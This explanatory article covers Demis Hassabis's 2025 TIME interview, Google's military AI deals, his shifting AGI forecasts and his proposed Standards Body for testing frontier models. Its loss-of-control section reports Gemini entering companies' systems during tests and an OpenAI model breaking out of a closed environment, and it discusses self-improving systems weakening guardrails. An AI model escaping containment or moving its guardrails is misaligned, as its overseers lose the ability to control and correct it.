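# Demis Hassabis's 2025 TIME interview on artificial general intelligence

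## What did TIME publish, and who was speaking?

In April 2025 TIME published two pieces about Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. The journalist Billy Perrigo wrote both for the TIME100, the magazine's yearly list of influential people. They cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis expected in perhaps five to ten years, and what he had given up to pursue it inside Google.

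Hassabis, a chess prodigy who captained England's under-11 team at the age of nine, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with a 20-year plan to build AGI. Google bought the company in January 2014, for $600 million according to 1843 magazine's *DeepMind and Google*. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined team. The laboratory's best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids alone. Amino acids are the small molecules that link into a chain, which folds to form the protein. DeepMind released AlphaFold for free, and researchers can now model in hours structures that used to take years. Hassabis and a colleague, John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

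### The profile and the interview

The profile, Perrigo's *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* (2025), is the longer narrative and ran in the TIME100 issue. It covers the Nobel Prize, the risks of AGI, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the future of work, with Perrigo's own doubts throughout. Perrigo met Hassabis five months after the call from the Nobel Foundation, so the meeting was in March 2025. Judging by one of the questions, they met in London.

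TIME published the interview in question-and-answer form on 27 April 2025. It appears on TIME's site as Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025) and on a partner site, with the same text, as Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). Hassabis discusses the best and worst outcomes of AGI, military customers, forecasts, digital assistants and privacy, jobs, and the "radical abundance" that AGI might bring.

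The two texts share many quotations and seem to come from one conversation, but in the profile Perrigo paraphrases Hassabis and selects from his answers. On military work, for example, the profile gives only one of Hassabis's reasons, that the world has become more dangerous. The interview also includes his argument about freely available AI models and his claim that Google's principles had not changed. The interview is therefore the better guide to what Hassabis said, although TIME condensed and edited it, and a few of his remarks appear only in the profile, such as his view that American export controls on AI chips are "fine".

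Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have; other companies use looser definitions. Alignment is the unsolved problem of making AI systems act in keeping with human values. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, so a company cannot take back weights it has published.

### Did Hassabis give up a principle for computing power?

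Perrigo built both the interview and the profile around whether Hassabis felt he had compromised on military use of DeepMind's technology in order to have the opportunity to build AGI. Building AGI takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies have. In the introduction to the interview, Perrigo writes that this gives Google "more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit". When he asked Hassabis about the compromise, Perrigo noted that Google had signed a contract in 2014 not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and now sold that technology to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. In the profile, Perrigo also worries about what Hassabis would concede once AGI was close, if he could not maintain this restriction while it was a distant promise.

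Accounts of the 2014 term agree that it excluded military use but differ on what else it covered. In August 2024, TIME described it as a promise against military and surveillance uses. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, quotes Hassabis as saying the agreement ruled out "military or intelligence purposes". Turner is a party to the dispute, having resigned over it in June 2026.

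The promise weakened as DeepMind lost its independence. According to TIME, the laboratory's leaders failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and the 2023 merger drew them further into Google. An independent ethics board that they had hoped would govern how their technology was used met once before Google replaced it with a company-wide policy, the AI Principles of 2018. Google's cloud business sold products containing DeepMind's technology to governments, including Israel's and its Ministry of Defense. Google said its main Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, was not aimed at classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Several employees told the magazine that the company could see little of what government customers did with its systems, which makes that assurance hard to check.

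Nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. In June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told a staff meeting that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the corresponding promises from its AI Principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new version. The table compares the old rules, as TIME and Turner quote them, with what Hassabis said remained.

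| Subject | AI Principles of 2018 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No explicit ban |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No explicit ban |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose conflicts with them | Google must still respect them |
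| Weighing harm | Google may build potentially harmful technology if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm |
| Military customers | Allowed | Allowed |

### Hassabis's answer

When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised, Hassabis said, "No, I don't think so." He said that geopolitics had become much more uncertain and that nobody could assume any longer that democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments. He said this work would also help it enter regulated industries such as banking and health care.

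Hassabis thought that models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama and those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were nearly as good as the best private ones, and that anybody could use them for anything. He treated that kind of AI as a commodity. For custom work, he said Google would concentrate on fields where it was "uniquely suited", and he named cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought helping was a moral duty.

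Hassabis had made much the same case two months earlier, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He added that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and noted that some countries were building them. Defense One (2018) described him as outspoken in his reservations about military AI, and that year he signed a pledge not to take part in or support the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

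The weakest part of the answer is the sentence "Nothing's changed about our principles." It is wrong as a description of the AI Principles document, which had lost two bans, and Hassabis himself had said moments before that "we've updated things recently". Turner pointed out the contradiction to colleagues at the time. Hassabis went on to say that the fundamental thing had always been to weigh benefits against harms, and the 2018 text did contain that test. But it also contained flat prohibitions. Removing them changed Google's principles in the ordinary sense of the word, because Google can now accept a weapons project that it would once have had to refuse, provided its executives judge the benefits large enough. Hassabis's statement to Axios that Google's "values and our intent" were the same is easier to defend and also much harder to test.

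Neither TIME text shows that Hassabis made the suggested bargain of military work in return for computing power. The reasons he gave also don't explain how the sales began. TIME had revealed a direct contract between Google and the Israeli military in April 2024, ten months before Google rewrote its principles. DeepMind may no longer have controlled the decision by then. One employee told TIME that spring, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more."

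According to Turner, Hassabis told his biographer that he first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust, but later worked to build trust inside Google so that he would have a seat "at the table" when safety questions arose. This was another kind of compromise, in which he gave up on a binding guarantee in return for personal influence. Its merit depends on what that influence achieved, and Turner thinks it achieved very little.

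### Google's military agreements since the interview

In July 2025, less than three months after the interview appeared, Google signed a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed similar ones. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Because the contracts commissioned new tools, they fall under the custom work that Hassabis had illustrated with cyber defence and biosecurity, though they cover far more than those two fields.

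Google's Gemini models also became an everyday tool for the American military. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, launched with Gemini and 80,000 users in December 2025. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million daily users, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department added rival models from xAI and OpenAI only at the end of August.

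At a staff meeting in January 2026, a Google DeepMind vice president said that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. TechSpot, citing Business Insider, reported that Hassabis was comfortable with this and again named cybersecurity and biosecurity as the areas where it made sense to support elected governments. But in February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

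The largest step came on 27 April 2026, exactly a year after TIME published the interview, when Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow the use of its AI in classified work, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. The full text is secret, but Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, relying on The Information, says the deal permits use for "any lawful government purpose". The parties reportedly agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google cannot veto what the government does. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*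 (2026).

Under these terms, the limits are statements of intent. They also leave room for autonomous weapons with some human oversight, which is looser than the opposition Hassabis voiced in 2025. Turner had tried to get firmer language by sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with draft contract terms and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner writes that they never answered. Turner argues that anyone who signed the 2018 pledge should now explain how staying at Google is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it, or leave. He concedes that Hassabis may have privately prevented something worse, but the reported terms show no sign of it.

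Events also weakened the argument that AI had become a commodity. Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful use" of its models, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Officials would have had little reason to press so hard if they could get the same service from free models. A different version of the argument still holds. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to work with the Pentagon, so a refusal by Google would have withheld little from it.

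The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the classified deal. Google went ahead and said it was proud to support national security. In 2018, a petition with more than 4,600 signatures had helped persuade the company to let Project Maven, a contract for analysing drone footage, lapse. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks. Staff were still leaving in October, when EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported the departure of two researchers.

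### From chief executive to chair

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, he and Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagements, and that the new role would let him put his full attention on "shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture". He would also do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which he continues to lead. Neither message mentions military work.

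Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. No one replaced Hassabis as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that the change came during a difficult summer in which Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late and senior researchers had left for competitors, with Jumper joining Anthropic. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle moved power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Hassabis still advises on models and research, but the managers who now run the laboratory report to Pichai.

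## When did Hassabis expect AGI, and how has the forecast held up?

In the interview, Hassabis told Perrigo that he worried about international standards and cooperation in "the final steps of AGI", and said, "Maybe we're five to 10 years out." He said that some people expected it sooner and that he wouldn't be surprised. He described his forecast as "like a probability distribution", with the chances spread over many years, but gave no percentages. By August 2026 he expected AGI sooner than he had in the interview, writing that it felt "close at hand".

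Hassabis had left open the possibility of AGI before 2030, but in the profile Perrigo wrote only that he "predicts AGI is somewhere between five and 10 years away", and called this rather pessimistic by industry standards. Anyone who read the profile alone would take the range as a firm prediction that AGI would not arrive sooner.

### Why the definition changes the date

Perrigo asked Hassabis about two shorter timelines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it could come as early as 2026. Hassabis answered that the timing partly depended on how AGI was defined, and that people had been watering down their definitions for various reasons, including to raise money.

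OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, AI that did better than people at most paid work would be AGI even if it never produced a new theory in physics. Hassabis's definition requires every human cognitive ability, so the date depends on the ability that takes machines longest to acquire. Two people who agree about the pace of research could therefore give forecasts years apart if they use different definitions.

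Differing definitions explain only part of the gap. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. That standard is nearly as high as Hassabis's, yet Amodei expected AI to meet it by early 2028.

Hassabis told Perrigo that his own definition had been "really consistent". His wording has stayed consistent, but the list of abilities he requires has grown. At Davos in January 2026, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that AGI would have to create a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart could. He also added physical intelligence, such as elite athletes' control over their bodies, and said robotics was still well short of it. He had required neither in the TIME interview, and both make his definition harder to meet.

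### Has any company declared AGI?

OpenAI has come closest. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether the model met the definition and ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI, according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

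The term AGI once had legal weight for OpenAI because reaching AGI was a trigger in its agreement with Microsoft. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Hassabis had objected to treating it as one in January, when Kantrowitz told him that Altman wished everyone could agree that the industry had "whooshed by" AGI. He also asked why companies that thought AGI was close would bother with advertising.

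By the charter's definition, the obvious evidence would be how well Astra does paid work. OpenAI left its own benchmark for this, GDPval, out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does report a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That is impressive, but mathematics is a small part of economically valuable work, and Hassabis wants a system that can pose such problems as well as solve them.

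Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said in September that AGI had arrived. According to Cheng (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Huang then said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents could build a company like Nvidia by themselves.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis thought existing AI was "missing that hypothesis generation", and his test for AGI is meant to detect that ability. He asked Perrigo whether an AI could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had in the 1900s.

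In February 2026, Hassabis proposed an experiment to address the question in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a public conversation at the Indian Institute of Science. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a version with a cut-off of 1905, in which the model also receives the period's puzzling experimental results and has to invent special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time.

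The choice of date matters a good deal because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A model with the later cut-off would start with both and have to find the mathematics connecting gravity with curved space and time. A model with the earlier cut-off would have neither, but special relativity needs much simpler mathematics, and other physicists had worked out parts of it before Einstein.

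In none of these versions did Hassabis set a pass mark. For general relativity, a reasonable one would be Einstein's field equations, which relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in it, or something equivalent. Judges could check the theory against two numbers:

- Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers already knew this in 1911.
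- Light that grazes the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers first measured this in 1919.

The model would also have to recognize which of its theories was right. If it wrote ten thousand theories and a modern physicist found relativity among them, the physicist would have done part of the work.

Hindsight can also get in through the training data, because old texts often come with later prefaces, notes and wrong dates. The prompt can introduce it too, since asking whether gravity might be geometry gives most of the answer away. Removing everything modern from the training data leaves much less text to learn from. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, tested Talkie, a fairly small model trained on text from before 1930. Talkie was good at recognising authentic period writing, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 22.6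 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If a model like Talkie failed the Einstein test, nobody could tell whether it lacked creativity or had learned too little physics.

Some of the pieces for a real attempt at the Einstein test now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) covers a model trained on text up to that year, close to the cut-off Hassabis suggested. Mentat reports that a hobbyist has run the test, although a failure at that scale would be weak evidence about larger models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes another approach, testing modern models on invented worlds whose physical laws they can't look up.

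Another objection is that the bar is too high. Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a system with all these abilities would be a superintelligence. "Of course not," Hassabis replied, because individual humans such as Einstein and Feynman had come up with new theories using ordinary human brains. Those examples do show the upper limit of human ability, but almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test despite having general intelligence. Passing wouldn't prove that a system was AGI either, since Hassabis also expects AGI to be consistent across every kind of task, and a system could be brilliant at physics and poor at planning. The test is better suited to checking whether a system can invent theories than whether it is AGI.

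### How the forecast moved

In TIME, Hassabis forecast a longer wait for AGI than he had three months earlier, in January 2025, when he said it was "probably three to five years away" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). In June he told WIRED there was about a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, and in July he gave a 50% chance by 2030 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*.

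Hassabis made several more forecasts in 2026. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) quoted him in February as saying AGI was five to eight years away. In April he saw "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to *Demis Hassabis*, an unofficial transcript of his 20VC podcast interview. In May he spoke at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June. The automatic transcript has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which must mean 2030. His July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a body to test frontier models but gave no number. The latest figure comes from an October interview with The Wall Street Journal, which Kanchwala reported.

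| When | Source | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kantrowitz | Probably three to five years | 2028 to early 2030 |
| April 2025 | Perrigo | Maybe five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| June 2025 | WIRED | About 50% in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | 50% by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Kantrowitz | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
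| February 2026 | IANS | Five to eight years | 2031 to 2034 |
| April 2026 | *Demis Hassabis* | Very good chance within five years | By early 2031 |
| May 2026 | McDowell | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | "Only a few short years" | None given |
| October 2026 | Kanchwala | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The whole range Hassabis gave in October 2026 falls before the earliest date he gave in April 2025. His earliest date is now about a year and a half sooner and his latest about five and a half years sooner, so the main change is that he no longer allows for a long wait. His earliest date now falls within Trump's term, as Altman's forecast did.

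The forecast has hardly moved since January 2025, however. "Three to five years" then meant January 2028 to January 2030, and the October 2026 window falls within that range. Hassabis said in the April interview that his view had "not really" changed since 2010, when he and his co-founder Shane Legg extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms and expected AGI to take about 20 years.

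Hassabis's forecasts also vary too much between conversations for each to count as a revision. On 17 February 2026, at IISc, he said a system able to pass the Einstein test was "a few years away". A day later he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI was five to eight years off. But he presented the October figure as a change, telling the Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

Hassabis gave his fullest reasons at Stanford. According to McDowell's transcript, he said AI agents and their use of tools had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year, and that several things he had expected later were arriving together. He also said he was speaking out because society did not have long to prepare. The Paper (2026), a Chinese news site, links the October figure to progress at Isomorphic Labs, but quotes nothing from Hassabis to support this. Better drug design would in any case be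 weak evidence that general intelligence was near.

### The missing breakthroughs

Sceptics have a good argument against all of these dates, which is that Hassabis himself says AGI may need discoveries nobody has made, and it is hard to see how anyone can predict when those will come. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that "one or two more big breakthroughs" were probably necessary. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (the material a model can take into account at once), and long-term reasoning and planning. He said nobody had solved continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its makers have finished training it.

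His lists vary between interviews, and he gives no separate date for any item. Some of the problems are also old. Researchers have worked since at least the early 1990s on hierarchical planning, in which a system breaks a distant goal into smaller ones.

The best reply is that a forecaster can project a trend without knowing each step, and that large gaps can close in ways nobody foresaw. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg could not have named the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because Google researchers only published it in 2017. Hassabis said at Stanford that its success with language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years.

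This shows that an unlisted breakthrough can arrive in time, but not that the next one will. The 2010 forecast isn't evidence yet either, because its date hasn't come. Hassabis could make his forecast much easier to test by giving a separate date for each missing ability. Continual learning would be a good one to start with, since people could check that prediction well before 2029.

### The nearer predictions

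Hassabis made three shorter-term predictions in the interview, and they have held up well. He was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026, less than 19 months after TIME published the interview.

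The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), after several independent checks. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hassabis was right, though the system belonged to a competitor.

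He was also right that coding assistants would be "very good" by 2026. That January, he praised Anthropic's Claude Code to Kantrowitz and said he had spent Christmas prototyping games with Gemini, which was getting him back into programming.

Hassabis may have been too cautious about automated AI research. Perrigo asked him about an automated researcher that could "contribute meaningfully", and he thought it was a few years away. In the profile, Perrigo set a higher standard, an agent that could "meaningfully automate the job". AI has arguably met the lower standard already. According to Fried, OpenAI said in September 2026 that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, the first time it had used them in this way. Hassabis himself had said in April that coding and mathematics tools were helping the leading laboratories build their next systems. Neither statement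 shows that AI can do a researcher's whole job, which includes choosing what to study.

### Can AI propose a worthy conjecture?

Hassabis also had the choice of question in mind when he made the Millennium Prize prediction. He told Perrigo that AGI should be able to come up with a worthy conjecture, not only solve one. The Riemann proof does not meet that standard, because Riemann supplied the question. AI systems had begun to solve the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Hassabis said in January 2026 that solving any number of them was still far from true invention.

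The line between solving and proposing is less clear than he suggests. Anyone writing a long proof has to guess many intermediate statements before proving them, and some of those guesses can be important mathematics. Some programs also produce conjectures. At IISc, the institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, mentioned one of them, the Ramanujan Machine, which proposes formulas for mathematical constants.

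No one has yet shown that AI can identify which conjectures are worth having. Hassabis called this ability "taste" and said it was probably the hardest thing in science for machines to imitate. He thought they would have to learn it by doing experiments, as graduate students do. Rangarajan doubted that the usual training on human ratings would help, because it pulls a model towards average answers, and suggested apprenticing a model to a single great scientist.

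Taste also takes a long time to test. Mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis because they have found, over more than 150 years, how much depends on it, so a good conjecture that an AI proposed in 2026 might take years to stand out.

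## What dangers did Hassabis name, and what cooperation would meet them?

Hassabis described two dangers to Perrigo. One was misuse, in which people use a capable AI system to do harm. The other was loss of control, in which an autonomous system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot correct it. In October 2026 he said AGI was two or three years away, which would leave little time to deal with either danger.

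### Misuse

Hassabis called AI a "dual purpose technology" and said that inverting a system's goals turns its good uses into harmful ones, so a system built to find cures could end up finding toxins. A program that designs medicines, for instance, has to predict which molecules are poisonous so it can avoid them, and someone could reverse that preference to make it look for poisons. Developers often can't remove the harmful ability without losing the useful one, so safety depends heavily on who gets access. Hassabis wanted to give access to people trying to cure diseases and deny it to "would-be bad actors", from individuals to rogue nations, which he called "a really hard conundrum".

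According to Perrigo's profile, Hassabis favoured testing models for dangerous capabilities, releasing them gradually with effective guardrails, and keeping the weights of the most powerful ones private. Google took a similar approach in July 2026 with 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws, which it offered at first only to governments and trusted partners (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). But restrictions can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it had turned to a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models hampered its defence, according to a Fortune story linked in Kahn's newsletter.

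A company that keeps its model's weights private can still respond if someone discovers a danger after release. The model runs on the company's own computers, and users only send requests and receive answers, so the company can add a filter, close accounts or switch the model off. A company that publishes the weights gives up these options. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies, and other people can train their own copy until it stops refusing harmful requests.

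Withholding weights only protects against a company's own models, though. Hassabis acknowledged this in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, published in July 2026. He said that within 18 months, open-source models outside any government's control could have the cyber capabilities of the time and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. He said the leading laboratories' future private models would bring risks too.

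Rivals can also catch up quickly. Days after that interview, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Kahn described it as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a level it reached much sooner than many people had expected. One company's caution may therefore provide only a little extra time.

### Loss of control

Hassabis asked how people could stay in charge of increasingly autonomous systems, understand what those systems were doing, and build guardrails "not movable by very highly capable systems that are self improving". Self-improvement makes this harder because a safety test covers only the version tested, and a guardrail that holds against that version may fail against a more capable successor. A system that helps build its successor could also weaken the guardrail without anyone noticing.

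In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express (September 2026) put the number of companies at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Failing to keep a model inside its test is much less serious than building a system that stops its makers from correcting it. An incident at OpenAI came closer to the problem of movable guardrails. Kahn reports that an unreleased model with conflicting instructions about where to post its results broke out of a closed environment to follow one of them. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards.

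At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis described the year's hacking incidents as "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought that existing systems were too weak to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up.

### Is the answer "somewhere in the middle"?

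Perrigo asked whether AI systems would escape human control by default or only in an unlikely extreme case. Hassabis said the risks were unknown. Winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were on both sides of the argument, and he thought the right answer was "somewhere in the middle".

The disagreement is a good reason to be unsure, but it doesn't show that the truth lies between the two camps. Suppose half the experts put the chance of losing control of AGI at 1% and the other half at 50%. Someone who trusted both groups equally might sensibly plan for a chance of about 25%, but either group could still be right. Most people would also consider a 25% chance of losing control a high risk, not a moderate one.

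Hassabis may have meant only that nobody could yet measure the risk, since he went on to say so. That claim is enough to support his practical advice, which was to study the danger before the systems arrive. He also mentioned evidence that control might be easier than the most pessimistic researchers had thought, but did not say what the evidence was.

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis cited the same disagreement to argue that "cautious optimism" was the correct strategy. Great uncertainty and high stakes do support caution. His optimism comes from his faith in human ingenuity, and he made it conditional on society giving itself enough time, which he said it was not doing.

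### The call for international standards

In 2025, Hassabis wanted international standards for how companies build AI systems, what goals companies give those systems, and how people use them. He said a system built anywhere could spread around the world, so careful work in one company or country would not be enough. He wanted governments, companies and researchers to cooperate.

Hassabis was not optimistic about international cooperation. In February 2025, he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules had "to be international" or nations would compete, and that the world's record on climate "doesn't bode well". The United States and Britain had just refused to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris. By June, he thought cooperation looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI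 cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

Hassabis told Perrigo that American export controls on AI chips were "fine", which is in tension with his wish to avoid choices that led to "an antagonistic kind of situation". The controls are meant to stop China's AI industry from overtaking America's. The two positions are compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while American export restrictions were in force, but the controls give China a reason to distrust any safety scheme that the United States leads.

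The American government was also hostile to global rules. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "bureaucracies and centralised control", while Hassabis asked for "smart regulation" of "the real risks" in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. In May, Hassabis argued for more international coordination within five to ten years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). He was then forecasting AGI for about 2030, so that coordination could come too late.

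### The Standards Body

In June 2026 the government intervened anyway, using export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call", and on 14 July he published his plan for a Standards Body.

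Hassabis modelled his proposed Standards Body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the Standards Body's money, which Hassabis said it would need to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should be in the majority.

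The scheme would work as follows:

1. The Standards Body picks a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds. A model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers check for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help where national security is involved.
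4. After release, the developer and the Standards Body work together on any critical weaknesses.
5. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
6. If the situation becomes serious enough, the Standards Body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The Standards Body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. It would initially consult the labs about the tests, but later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

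Several important details are missing. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over a model the day before release and still comply. Hassabis wrote that compulsory testing "could quickly follow", but gave no date and no measure of when the tests would be good enough. He also did not say who would order a slowdown, or on what evidence. The fourth step would do little for a model with public weights, because its developer cannot repair copies that other people hold, so safety would depend almost entirely on the test before release.

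The plan is also narrower than what Hassabis asked for in 2025. It covers what models can do and whether they deceive, but includes almost nothing about what goals companies should give them or how governments may use them. The omission of government use matters for Google, which once promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares Hassabis's proposal with those of two rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. The international standards that Hassabis had described to Perrigo are closer to Altman's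 idea than to the Standards Body.

### Would it be independent, and would it reach far enough?

Critics worry that the industry would capture the Standards Body. Its rules might shut out smaller competitors, or the body might go easy on the large companies that fund it.

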